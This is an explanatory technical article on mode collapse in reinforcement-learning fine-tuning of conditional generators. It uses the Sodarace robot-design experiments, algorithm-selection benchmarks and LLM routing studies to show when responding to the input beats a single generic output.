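# Mode collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of generators: when one output is used for every condition

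## What does it mean for a generator to stop being conditional?

In mode collapse, a generative model's outputs narrow during training to a few forms or a single one. One variety appears when developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune a generator (such as a language model, an image model or a model that writes programs) whose output should suit its input. The generator ends up producing much the same output whatever the input.

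Suppose a language model writes programs that describe simple walking robots, and each request specifies a terrain, such as flat ground, a tunnel or a field of bumps. After training, it returns the same robot every time, one that copes tolerably with some of the terrains. The task comes from *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), where the trained models tended to produce a different robot for each terrain instead.

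In this example, the terrain is the condition, x, and the robot is the output, y. The policy, π(y|x), is the generator seen as a probability distribution over outputs given the condition. A generator is conditional to the extent that this distribution changes with x.

### The training loop

Each training step begins with a condition x, drawn from whatever mix of conditions the developers have chosen. The policy produces one or more outputs y for it. A reward function r(x, y) then scores each output: a simulator measures how far the robot travels, a checker compares an answer with the known solution, or a second model estimates how much people would like the text. Finally the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, so that outputs scoring above some baseline become more probable and outputs scoring below it become less so. Over many steps this pushes up the objective

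J = E_x E_y r(x, y),

where E_x is an average over conditions, weighted by how often they appear in training, and E_y is an average over the outputs that the policy produces for x. Nothing in J rewards outputs for differing between conditions. The condition matters only through r(x, y), so the policy has a reason to respond to x only where the reward does. And because J is an average, a poor score on a rare terrain costs little if the common terrains go well.

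**Advantage.** In the simplest form of the update, the reward multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*). If every robot scores between 10 and 12, this pushes up the probability of every sampled robot, including the bad ones. Practitioners therefore replace the reward with the advantage, which *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) defines as A = r(x, y) − b, where b is a baseline such as the average score. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, it reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, because probabilities sum to one and the baseline's effect therefore averages to zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a value function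 to supply the baseline (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey).

**The group baseline.** *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments. It computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four robots for one terrain receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. GRPO compares outputs only within the same condition, so a reward of 0.4 gives a positive advantage on a terrain where the group averages 0.2 and a negative one where it averages 0.6. When all the outputs in a group receive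 the same reward, every advantage is zero, and that condition contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

Many training runs subtract a **KL penalty** for moving away from the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes a learned reward without restraint may exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. In experiments with sparse rewards, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO's error rose during training when the penalty was removed, though that penalty tied the policy to its own recent version rather than to a starting model. Olmo 3, an open family of language models, was trained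 with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective to stop the policy from settling too early. Yang and colleagues note that too small a weight doesn't prevent this, while too large a weight makes outputs excessively random. They also say the bonus's role in language-model training is unclear, since developers have achieved strong results both with and without it. For a given condition x, the bonus rewards randomness equally whether or not the outputs have anything to do with x.

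### Two ways to lose variety

The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes it as a generator mapping several different input values to the same output point. Complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common, for instance when many images showed different views of the same dog. The inputs were typically random noise, so a repeated output meant a loss of variety rather than a failure to follow a request. Writers on language models often use the phrase for a policy that concentrates on a few responses to a single prompt, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it.

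A standard identity from information theory separates that concentration from the robot designer's failure. Let X be a condition drawn at random and Y the output that the policy gives for it. Then

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the entropy of all the outputs pooled across conditions. H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once the condition is known, so it measures variety within a condition. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the condition from the output. When I(X;Y) is zero, the output is independent of the condition.

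When a generator collapses within a condition, H(Y|X) falls toward zero, and two requests for a tunnel robot return the same robot. Collapse across conditions means that I(X;Y) falls toward zero, so the generator draws from the same distribution whether the request is for a tunnel robot or a bump robot.

Each term can be high or low regardless of the other. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) names the four combinations in a study of language-model agents, where Y is the reasoning an agent writes before acting. The table below applies these names to a robot designer facing four equally common terrains. Entropy is in bits, and a choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of two bits.

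| Variety within a condition | Mutual information | Pooled entropy | What the generator does | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (2 bits) | High (2 bits) | 4 bits | Picks at random among four designs made for that terrain | Diverse reasoning |
| High (2 bits) | Zero | 2 bits | Picks at random among the same four designs on every terrain | Template collapse |
| Zero | High (2 bits) | 2 bits | Gives each terrain its own fixed design | Compressed reasoning |
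| Zero | Zero | 0 bits | Gives every terrain the same design | Low-entropy collapse |

The two middle rows have the same pooled entropy. Counting distinct robots across a whole test run would give four in both cases, although one generator has a specialist for each terrain and the other ignores the terrain. Entropy within each condition distinguishes them, but it is higher for the generator that ignores terrain, which is the wrong ranking for anyone who wants terrain-specific robots.

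Cases like the bottom row occur in real training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from language-model training, describes a coding run in which the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens although the task required multi-line edits. The policy could almost never produce a correct answer, and a short, safe output at least did not make matters worse. The account does not report mutual information, but a four-token output can reflect little of the task.

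High mutual information doesn't guarantee quality either. A generator would still score the full two bits if it consistently assigned a different but wrong robot to each terrain, or if it wrote the same program every time and changed only a comment naming the terrain.

### How much variety one model family loses within a prompt

Collapse within a condition is the better measured of the two. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked it through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave 13 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) 15 tasks each, from school mathematics to story writing, and drew 16 outputs per prompt. One of their measures, the Vendi score, converts the similarities among the 16 outputs into an effective number of different outputs. It ranges from 1, when all 16 are identical, to 16, when they have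 nothing in common.

The base model averaged about 3.4 effective modes per prompt, and the fully trained models about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average ended at 1.3. On story prompts, however, one model's wording became more varied while its stories became more similar. Its score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

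Reinforcement learning caused little of the average loss in semantic diversity. Two of the training lineages went through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), then preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), then reinforcement learning. In the lineage trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, preference optimization removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the lineage trained to answer directly, the three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity. Some results differed from these averages. On GSM8K, for example, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of base diversity in the direct-answer lineage.

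Part of the loss of diversity comes from the model making fewer assorted errors. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K questions correctly, and the final reasoning model answered 93%. To separate this effect from the rest of the loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On the mathematics tasks, 57 to 64% remained, and on HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% did.

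All of these measures compare outputs for the same prompt, so they can't detect collapse across conditions. A model that answered "12" to every question would have a Vendi score near 1, and so would a model that gave one fixed, correct answer to each question. The accuracy figures rule out such collapse here, because a model that ignored the questions could not get 93% of GSM8K right. On mathematics, these models belong in the third row of the table.

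### When concentration within a condition does no harm

For a fixed condition x, the objective J is an average of rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average is largest when all the weight is on the highest reward, so if one output is best for x, the optimal policy produces it every time. Petrenko and colleagues call it trivial that an optimal policy can be deterministic.

Training tends to narrow the range of outputs even when several tie for best under the objective. Huang and colleagues analyzed a process that gives every response a reward of 1, so that the average update is zero. They proved that, under a concavity condition on the entropy, the expected entropy still falls because sampling noise accumulates over repeated updates. The same argument holds with a reward of −1 for every response, even though that penalizes the most likely responses most often.

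Whether the narrowing matters depends on the task. *Evolution through Large Models* calls it "sensible" for a generator to always return the same robot for a given terrain, because each terrain should have a dominant robot, but adds that this may not hold where the environment keeps changing. *Forty Shades of Blue* similarly contrasts a question about Albert Einstein's birthday, which has one correct answer, with a request to name a shade of blue, which has many good ones.

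Even when a question has a single correct answer, concentration helps only if the policy has concentrated on that answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the majority answer of 16 samples was less accurate than the single best guess for every model, because the models had converged on the misconception.

### When the reward is at fault, and when training is

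A generator that gives one output for every condition is still failing if the conditions require different outputs. This failure has two possible causes, which can produce identical outputs.

In one case, a constant output is optimal under the reward as written. Some researchers train models without answer keys by sampling several answers to a question and rewarding those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the policy converges on whichever answer it already favored, right or wrong. The proof concerns a single prompt, but a model that answers "12" to every question would earn the full reward on all of them, because its sampled answers always match. More training or a better algorithm would therefore not correct the collapse.

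In the other case, better outputs exist and the reward ranks them correctly, but training doesn't reach them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a small example with one prompt. The best response earns 1, a second earns slightly less (0.953 in one version), and dozens of others earn nothing. The starting model gives the runner-up twice the probability of the best response. Each update changes the model's internal score for a response in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. If the best response has probability 0.1 and the runner-up 0.2, the average reward is about 0.29, and the product is about 0.07 for the best response and 0.13 for the runner-up. The runner-up's lead therefore grows, while the average reward rises steadily because the zero-reward responses lose probability.

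With exact updates, the best response eventually recovers, but only after its position has become exponentially worse. A real run learns only from the outputs it samples, so it may stop sampling the best response long before this recovery. A generic robot that starts out more likely than any specialist is in the runner-up's position on every terrain.

The reward curve rises and then levels off in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A direct check is to collect an output tailored to each condition, by search or by hand, and score them with the same reward function. If their average score is higher than the constant output's average, the reward function was not what kept the generator from being conditional.

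## What happened when a language model was trained to design robots for different terrains?

The generator collapsed to one design twice in the robot experiments of *Evolution through Large Models*, which a team at OpenAI published in June 2022. In preliminary runs, it came to produce a single robot for a mixture of terrains. The team then chose terrains on which no single robot could do well, and the generator learned to design a different robot for each. In a separate experiment with tunnels of varying height, it produced the same robot for every height.

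### Robots written as programs

The experiments used Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation that began as a web application in which people designed walking robots by hand. A Sodarace robot, or walker, consists of point masses joined by springs. Some springs oscillate, each with its own amplitude and phase, which makes the walker move. The simulator runs a walker on a terrain for a fixed time and measures how far its center of mass travels horizontally.

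The language model writes a short Python program that produces the list of masses and springs. One of the team's hand-written starting programs draws a square, puts a mass in the middle and connects it to the four corners, using oscillating springs for three of them.

The team could not begin with reinforcement learning because a model with no experience of Sodarace almost never writes a working walker. Nearly every reward would be zero, and the updates would have nothing to reinforce. No collection of Sodarace programs existed to train the model on, so the team generated one. A language model trained on code edits made changes to the hand-written programs, and a search algorithm called MAP-Elites selected among the results. MAP-Elites divides the possible designs into cells, here 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass, and keeps the best walker found for each cell, so the search collects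 many kinds of walker and not only the fastest kind. The whole search was run on flat ground.

The team then trained a language model with 300 million parameters to imitate these programs. They compiled two training sets. One kept the roughly 280,000 programs that scored at least 50% as high as the best walker in the same cell, and the other raised the cutoff to 80% and kept about 95,000. Setting the cutoff within each cell kept slow but unusual bodies in the data in case a later terrain suited them. The team left out one family of walkers that scored well on flat ground through chaotic motion, because preliminary experiments suggested that including them harmed the reinforcement-learning stage.

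The resulting model was unconditional. It wrote varied, working walkers, but it had no input that described a terrain.

### Giving the model a terrain

To make the model conditional, the team added a terrain embedding network. This network turns a terrain x into a vector f(x) of the same size as the vectors that represent tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. The vector goes in front of the program as if it were an extra token. The model then writes the program one token at a time, so the probability of a whole program y is

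π(y|x) = ∏ π(y_i | y_<i, f(x)),

where y_i is the i-th token and y_<i stands for all the tokens before it. The terrain can influence every token, but nothing in the formula forces it to. If the model gives f(x) no weight, the policy is unconditional again.

The team tried two versions of the network. One stored a separate learned vector for each terrain, which added few parameters but could not represent a terrain outside the training set. The other passed a picture of the terrain through ResNet50, an image-recognition network. This version could in principle handle new terrains, but it added many parameters that had to be trained from the reward alone. Neither version had been trained on terrains paired with suitable walkers, so each had to learn which walkers suited which terrains by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

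### Choosing terrains that no single walker can handle

In preliminary experiments, training tended to "gravitate" toward a single program that performed reasonably on a subset of the terrains. The team did not publish scores for these runs, list the terrains, or report how many runs collapsed, so readers cannot tell how much less reward the single walker earned than a set of walkers specialized for each terrain would have.

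The team responded by switching to a small set of terrains, chosen so that any single walker would score badly on at least one of them. A policy could then reach a high average only by using the terrain input.

| Terrain | What limits a walker there | Design that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Left wall | The models' walkers can't climb the wall | One that travels right |
| Right wall | The models' walkers can't climb the wall | One that travels left |
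| Tunnel | The ceiling stops tall walkers | A short body, though short walkers are usually slower |
| Bumpy | Walkers that do well on flat ground tend to do poorly | One that moves in a different way |

Each experiment used both wall terrains and either the tunnel or the bumpy ground, in equal proportions. The reward was the absolute distance traveled, so a walker could go in either direction unless a wall blocked it.

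An example with invented numbers shows how much reward is lost by using one walker for all three terrains. Suppose a tall walker covers 90 units on open ground, and a short one covers 60 both on open ground and in the tunnel. A wall stops either walker almost at once, and the tunnel's low ceiling stops the tall one. A tall walker that heads right earns 90 on the terrain with the left wall and nothing on the other two, an average of 30. A short walker that heads right earns 60 with the left wall, 0 with the right wall and 60 in the tunnel, an average of 40. Three specialists earn 90, 90 and 60 on the same terrains, an average of 80, so the best single walker earns only half of the available reward.

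### Training and results

The team trained with PPO, starting both the policy and the value function from the unconditional language model and giving each its own terrain embedding network. In preliminary experiments, the team found it important to add a KL term that kept the policy close to the unconditional model. Each run lasted 100 iterations of 1,024 samples, or about 102,000 programs. The team did three runs with different random seeds for each combination of training set and terrain set.

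For comparison, the researchers drew 1,024 walkers from the training data and 1,024 from the unconditional model, tested them all, and took the best one for each terrain. This is a demanding standard because it compares the trained models' average scores with the best score from a large sample.

The trained models passed the main test. They tended to design a different walker for each terrain. These walkers performed well on their own terrain but made no progress on the others, so the differences between them mattered.

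In most cases, the trained models matched or beat the best sampled walkers, though not always by a significant margin. On the tunnel set with the 50% cutoff, the model with learned terrain vectors did better than both the training data and the unconditional model. With the 80% cutoff, every stage scored higher, but reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on the best walkers in the data. The starting model could therefore already produce good specialists if a thousand walkers were sampled from it. Much of what reinforcement learning added was the ability to produce the right one for the terrain on the first try.

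The starting data also shaped which specialists appeared. Very short walkers emerged for the tunnel. In earlier experiments, the evolutionary search found a wheel-like walker, and after reinforcement learning the model consistently produced the wheel for bumpy ground. The search runs used for the final experiments did not find the wheel again.

Some training runs diverged, more often with the image network, which had only one picture of each terrain to learn from. The team excluded a small number of diverged runs from the averages, so the published scores describe performance when training is stable and don't measure how often it diverges. Reinforcement learning also became unstable when the team used a much smaller set of 13,000 programs as the starting data.

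The models were trained and evaluated on the same three terrains. A model that had memorized three programs and used the terrain vector to look up the right one would get the same scores. The experiment shows that the models' output depends on the terrain, but it can't show whether they could design a walker for an unfamiliar one.

### The same walker for every tunnel

The experiment with tunnels of varying height was meant to test whether the generator had learned more than a lookup table. Tall walkers move faster but can't get through low tunnels, so the ideal generator would make its walkers taller as the ceiling rises. The team used the image network, hoping it would learn a smooth relationship between ceiling height and walker height.

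Instead, the models repeatedly converged on one walker for all heights. The team described it as a local optimum that worked "reasonably" well on almost all of the tunnels, and considered it suboptimal because it could not get through all of them. That inference is fair if the model could write a shorter walker that fits the lowest tunnels, and the main experiment suggests that it could. This collapse therefore looks like a failure of training rather than a consequence of the reward. But the team published only videos of the collapsed walkers, without scores for them or for walkers tailored to each height. The loss in average reward may have been small if the walker failed in only a few tunnels and was nearly as fast as the alternatives elsewhere.

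The result apparently came from a failure to connect the picture of a tunnel with the height of a walker, rather than from an inability to control height. In informal tests, the team trained versions of the starting model on programs labeled with the walker's height, width, mass and score. These models could reliably match a given height, width and mass within the range of the training data, although they struggled with sizes the team had deliberately held out. But when the team used a model of this kind in the tunnel experiment, it did no better than the others.

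The team speculated that unconditional solutions are simpler and easier for reinforcement learning to find, so models drift toward them whenever these solutions work tolerably well. The contrast between the two experiments fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the experiments differed in more than how well a single walker could do. The tunnel experiment used the image network, which was already less stable with three terrains, and it replaced a few distinct terrains with a smooth range. No reported comparison varies only how well a single walker can do while keeping the model and the terrain network the same.

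For future work, the team proposed making the task easier by sampling many walkers from the unconditional model, keeping the best for each terrain, and training on the resulting terrain-walker pairs before reinforcement learning. *ELM*, an open-source replication project, listed the PPO stage among its milestones, but its repository contains no results for that stage.

### Later generators of robots and machines

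Most later design systems cannot show whether the terrain results generalize, because they either leave the generator's parameters unchanged or train it on one task at a time.

In *LASeR*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to design soft robots made of small blocks. They used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train only the controller that moves each robot. The language model's parameters never change, but its prompt includes earlier designs and their scores. The researchers ran a separate search for each task, with up to 1,000 robot evaluations.

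They also tested whether the model could adapt designs to a new terrain. They gave it successful robots from a basic walking task, along with a description of either a rope bridge or a flight of stairs, and asked for suitable designs. On average over ten robots, the new designs outperformed the original walkers on the new terrain. A language model can therefore adapt a design to a described terrain without training on that terrain. Because the model itself was not trained with a reward, the result does not show whether reinforcement learning would preserve this ability.

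*RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) also placed language models inside an evolutionary search and used reinforcement learning to control the robots. The evolutionary search fitted bodies to terrains, finding specialized designs across four terrain types, including wheeled quadrupeds and hexapods.

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, to build machines in the physics game Besiege. One task rewarded vehicles for the distance they traveled, and another rewarded catapults for how high and how far they threw a boulder. The researchers trained a separate model for each task, so no model had to build both vehicles and catapults during training.

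Instead, they observed that designs within a task became less varied. In one catapult run, they sampled 20 machines every 40 training steps and counted the edits needed to turn one machine's structure into another's. The average fell from 10.9 edits at step 40 to 2.4 at step 400, compared with 15.7 for catapults built by human players. Training mostly adjusted the positions and orientations of parts and rarely produced a different mechanism.

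Zhang and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other task. When they asked the catapult-trained model for vehicles, 28 of its 50 machines were valid, compared with 42 of 50 for the vehicle-trained model. Its best vehicle went almost as far as the vehicle-trained model's best, scoring 43.7 against 45.7. This suggests that the model's output still depended on the request after training on one task, although the best of 50 samples is a noisy measure.

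A recent system for designing mechanical parts comes closer to the terrain experiments, because each model learned from many different requests. In *PhyCAD*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train language models on 62,670 design tasks, each with its own shape description, dimension ranges, loads, and limits on stress, displacement and mass. Unlike the Sodarace model, these models had learned from 11,024 requests paired with suitable programs before reinforcement learning.

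The researchers evaluated five models on 3,373 held-out tasks. After supervised training, 22 to 37% of the designs met every requirement, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning raised this to 39 to 58%. The researchers did not measure collapse across conditions, but a complete collapse is implausible because 88 to 94% of the designs after reinforcement learning fell within the requested size range in all three dimensions. A model that produced the same part for every task would fail whenever a task called for a different size.

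The design of the reward made a large difference. The successful version ranked designs first by how many stages of checking they passed, then by finer measures of quality. When Cui and colleagues trained one of the models without this hierarchy, the share of designs that formed a valid solid, which every task requires, rose from 90 to 98%. But the share within the requested dimensions, which vary by task, fell from 65 to 61%, and the share meeting every requirement fell from 22 to 19%.

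## When is a separate output for each condition better than the best single output?

The generator in *Evolution through Large Models* became conditional once the team chose a set of terrains, such as ones with walls on opposite sides, where any single walker would fail on at least one. With other sets of conditions, a generator can gain much less by responding to the condition. The possible gain is the average reward when the best output is chosen separately for each condition, minus the average reward when the best single output is used for all of them.

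### The value of conditioning

A generator that gives the same output for every condition can earn at most

V_one = max_y E_x r(x, y).

To find V_one, average each output's reward over the conditions, weighting each condition by how often it appears, and take the highest average. A generator that chooses an output for each condition can earn up to

V_cond = E_x max_y r(x, y).

V_cond is the highest reward available under each condition, averaged over the conditions. The value of conditioning is V_cond − V_one. In decision theory, this difference is called the expected value of perfect information, the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the state of the world before acting.

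The value of conditioning is never negative. Let y* be the best single output. Under any condition x, the best output for x earns at least as much as y* does:

max_y r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y*).

Averaging both sides over conditions gives V_cond ≥ V_one. Subtracting one average from the other gives

V_cond − V_one = E_x [max_y r(x, y) − r(x, y*)].

The bracket is the reward that y* gives up under condition x. Since it can't be negative, its average is zero only if y* gives up nothing under almost every condition, meaning all conditions except some whose total probability is zero. So V_cond equals V_one exactly when some single output is optimal for almost every condition. That output need not be the only optimal one. Each condition may have several best outputs, and the value of conditioning is zero as long as one output is among the best for all of them. (The proof assumes that a best output exists,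 which is true when programs have a maximum length and there are finitely many of them.)

A generator that ignores the condition can't raise its average reward above V_one by randomizing its output. It draws from the same distribution every time, so its average reward is a weighted average of the individual outputs' average rewards, the highest of which is V_one. V_one also has a lower bound. With n conditions and no negative rewards, it is at least V_cond/n. V_cond is a sum of n terms, one for each condition, so at least one term is V_cond/n or more. The best output for that condition has an average reward at least that high, even if it gets no reward for the other conditions.

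### One payoff table and five changes to it

Suppose there are two equally common conditions and three possible outputs. G is a generic output, and S1 and S2 are specialists.

| Output | Reward under condition 1 | Reward under condition 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best single output is G, so V_one is 0.7. A generator that gives S1 under condition 1 and S2 under condition 2 earns 1, so V_cond is 1 and the value of conditioning is 0.3. Small changes to the table make this value larger, smaller or zero.

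| Change | Best single output | V_one | V_cond | Value of conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | G | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| G is not available | S1 or S2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Condition 1 makes up 90% of training | S1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No output can earn more than 0.7 | G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pass/fail reward with a pass mark of 0.8 | S1 or S2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| G earns 1 under both conditions | G | 1 | 1 | 0 |

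**Conflict between conditions.** Without G, the table resembles the two wall terrains. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, uses the same payoffs to show that the order of averaging and maximizing matters when comparing language models. However, conditions can differ greatly without conflicting. If G earns 1 in both conditions, a generator gains nothing by telling them apart.

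**Frequency.** If condition 1 appears with probability p, G still averages 0.7, S1 averages p and S2 averages 1 − p. The value of conditioning is therefore 1 − max(0.7, p, 1 − p). It stays at 0.3 while p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is 0.9, the best single output is S1, which is perfect for condition 1 and useless for condition 2. Using S1 for both conditions lowers the average score by only 0.1, but a user who needs an output for condition 2 gets nothing useful. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of questions on up to 30 topics: the advantage of choosing a model for each question grew almost steadily as the mix of topics became more diverse.

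**Caps and pass marks.** A developer might cap the reward at 0.7 because a robot that good is acceptable. Using G under both conditions then earns as much as using each specialist under its own condition, so the reward no longer determines which of the two policies training reaches. A pass/fail reward can instead favor conditioning, depending on the pass mark. With a mark of 0.7, G passes under both conditions and conditioning is worth nothing, but with a mark of 0.8, G fails under both and conditioning is worth 0.5. Conditioning has no value whenever one output passes under every condition, as any constant answer does when the reward is for agreement among a model's own answers.

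**Average or worst case.** The objective J is an average, but a developer may care more about the condition on which an output does worst. By that standard, G scores 0.7 and each specialist scores 0, however common the conditions are. When condition 1 makes up 90% of training, switching from average to worst-case scoring changes the best single output from S1 to G. It also raises the value of conditioning from 0.1 to 0.3, because the pair of specialists still scores 1 under both conditions. Worst-case scoring protects rare conditions, but it can also lead a generator to produce more generic outputs. It also makes randomness useful. If G is unavailable, any constant output has a worst case of 0, while a generator that picks S1 or S2 by coin toss averages 0.5 under each condition without using the condition as input.

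### Measured gaps in algorithm selection

Researchers who study algorithm selection have measured V_one and V_cond for decades under different names. In 1976, the computer scientist John Rice posed the problem of choosing, from several algorithms for the same kind of problem, the one that will do best on a particular instance. In the payoff table, the instance is the condition and the algorithm is the output. The algorithm with the best average performance is called the single best solver, and an imaginary selector that always picks the best algorithm for the instance is called the virtual best solver. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, explain that the performance gap between the two is large when different algorithms are best on different instances and the winners on some instances do poorly on others, which is the pattern of S1 and S2.

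*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) lists the gap for 23 benchmarks. The table shows five from 2017. The last column is the factor by which the virtual best solver improves on the single best one, excluding instances that no algorithm finished in time.

| Task | Algorithms | Instances | Measure | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether quantified logical formulas are true | 24 | 825 | Running time | 265 |
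| Constraint problems | 8 | 100 | Running time | 61 |
| Satisfiability of logical formulas | 31 | 1,614 | Running time | 30 |
| Constraint problems | 8 | 100 | Solution quality | 1.7 |
| Choosing a machine-learning method for a dataset | 30 | 105 | Prediction quality | 1.02 |

Running-time gaps can be this large because one algorithm may never finish an instance that another solves quickly, and the competitions scored a timeout as ten times the limit. The two rows on constraint problems use the same algorithms and instances but different measures, and the gap changes from 61-fold to 1.7-fold. Whether a set of conditions needs specialists therefore depends on the reward as well as the conditions.

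According to Kerschke and colleagues, the best real selectors for combinatorial problems closed between 25% and 96% of the gap, depending on the collection. The winner of the 2017 competition left an average of 38% open, and the two lowest-ranked entries did worse on average than always choosing the single best solver.

Language-model routing is a newer version of the same problem. A program called a router chooses which of several models answers each question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded every model's score on every question for two groups of models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

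| Choice of model | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 larger models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router tested | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Best model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The last two rows both show V_cond, one with whole datasets as conditions and the other with single questions. Splitting a condition into narrower ones cannot lower V_cond, since a generator can always give the narrower conditions the same output. The routers come close to the figure for whole datasets but stay far below the one for single questions. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is the coarse difference between, say, mathematics and code.

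A small study by Lee (2026), *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, supports the same conclusion. Lee gave 14 models the same 294 questions twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model answered 245 correctly. Of the 49 it missed, 29 were answered correctly by at least one other model. Assigning one fixed model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of those 29, and allowing a different model for each language recovered 2 more. Only the remaining 6 required a finer choice of model. Lee fitted and scored these assignments on the same questions, so the results are somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

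A generator of robots or programs might likewise get most of the benefit of conditioning by distinguishing a few broad kinds of condition. The comparison is limited, though, because a router chooses from a fixed list of models, while a generator can produce new outputs, including better specialists and better generic designs.

### Estimating the gap for a trained generator

A researcher can estimate the value of conditioning for a particular generator by scoring every output under every condition in a table like the one for G, S1 and S2, with a row for each output and a column for each condition. The highest row average estimates V_one, and the average of each column's highest entry estimates V_cond. The generator's own score is the average of the entries that pair an output with a condition the generator produced it for.

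The rows must include outputs from other sources, such as the starting model, a search algorithm or a human designer. A generator that has collapsed onto G supplies only one row. Every column's highest entry is then 0.7, and the estimated value of conditioning is zero even though S1 and S2 exist. Missing outputs can bias the estimate in either direction:

- If no one has found S2, the best known output for condition 2 is G, V_cond appears to be 0.85, and the estimated gap is 0.15 instead of 0.3.
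- If no one has found G, V_one appears to be 0.5 and the estimated gap is 0.5.

A fair test therefore requires a serious search for one good output for all conditions as well as a search for specialists.

Comparing the generator's score with that of the best constant output shows whether its responses to the condition are useful. Researchers can also report the share of the available gain it achieves, which is its score minus V_one, divided by the gap V_cond − V_one. This ratio is undefined when the gap is zero and unstable when the gap is tiny. For that reason, *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) averages the per-instance ratio only over instances on which the single best and virtual best solvers differ.

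**The shuffling test.** A second check keeps the generator's outputs but assigns them to conditions at random, then measures how far the average reward falls. If π̄(y) is the policy averaged over all conditions, the fall is

E_x E_{y~π(y|x)} r(x, y) − E_x E_{y~π̄(y)} r(x, y).

When the policy ignores the condition, π(y|x) and π̄(y) are the same distribution, so the fall is zero. Statisticians use a similar comparison for rules that assign medical treatments to individual patients. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) compares such a rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random, so that a rule doesn't score well just because it treats the right proportion.

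The next table applies the test to five generators, using the original payoffs. In every row, the best constant output is G, which earns 0.7.

| What the generator does | Its score | Score after shuffling | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Picks S1 or S2 at random, whatever the condition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always gives the right specialist | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives the right specialist 65% of the time | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
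| Always gives the wrong specialist | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The generator that is right 65% of the time responds to the condition, and shuffling lowers its score, but it would score higher by giving G every time. A drop after shuffling is evidence that a generator uses the condition. Only a comparison with the best constant output shows whether using the condition gives a higher reward than ignoring it. A generator whose score doesn't drop may still be using the condition to vary its outputs in ways that don't affect the reward.

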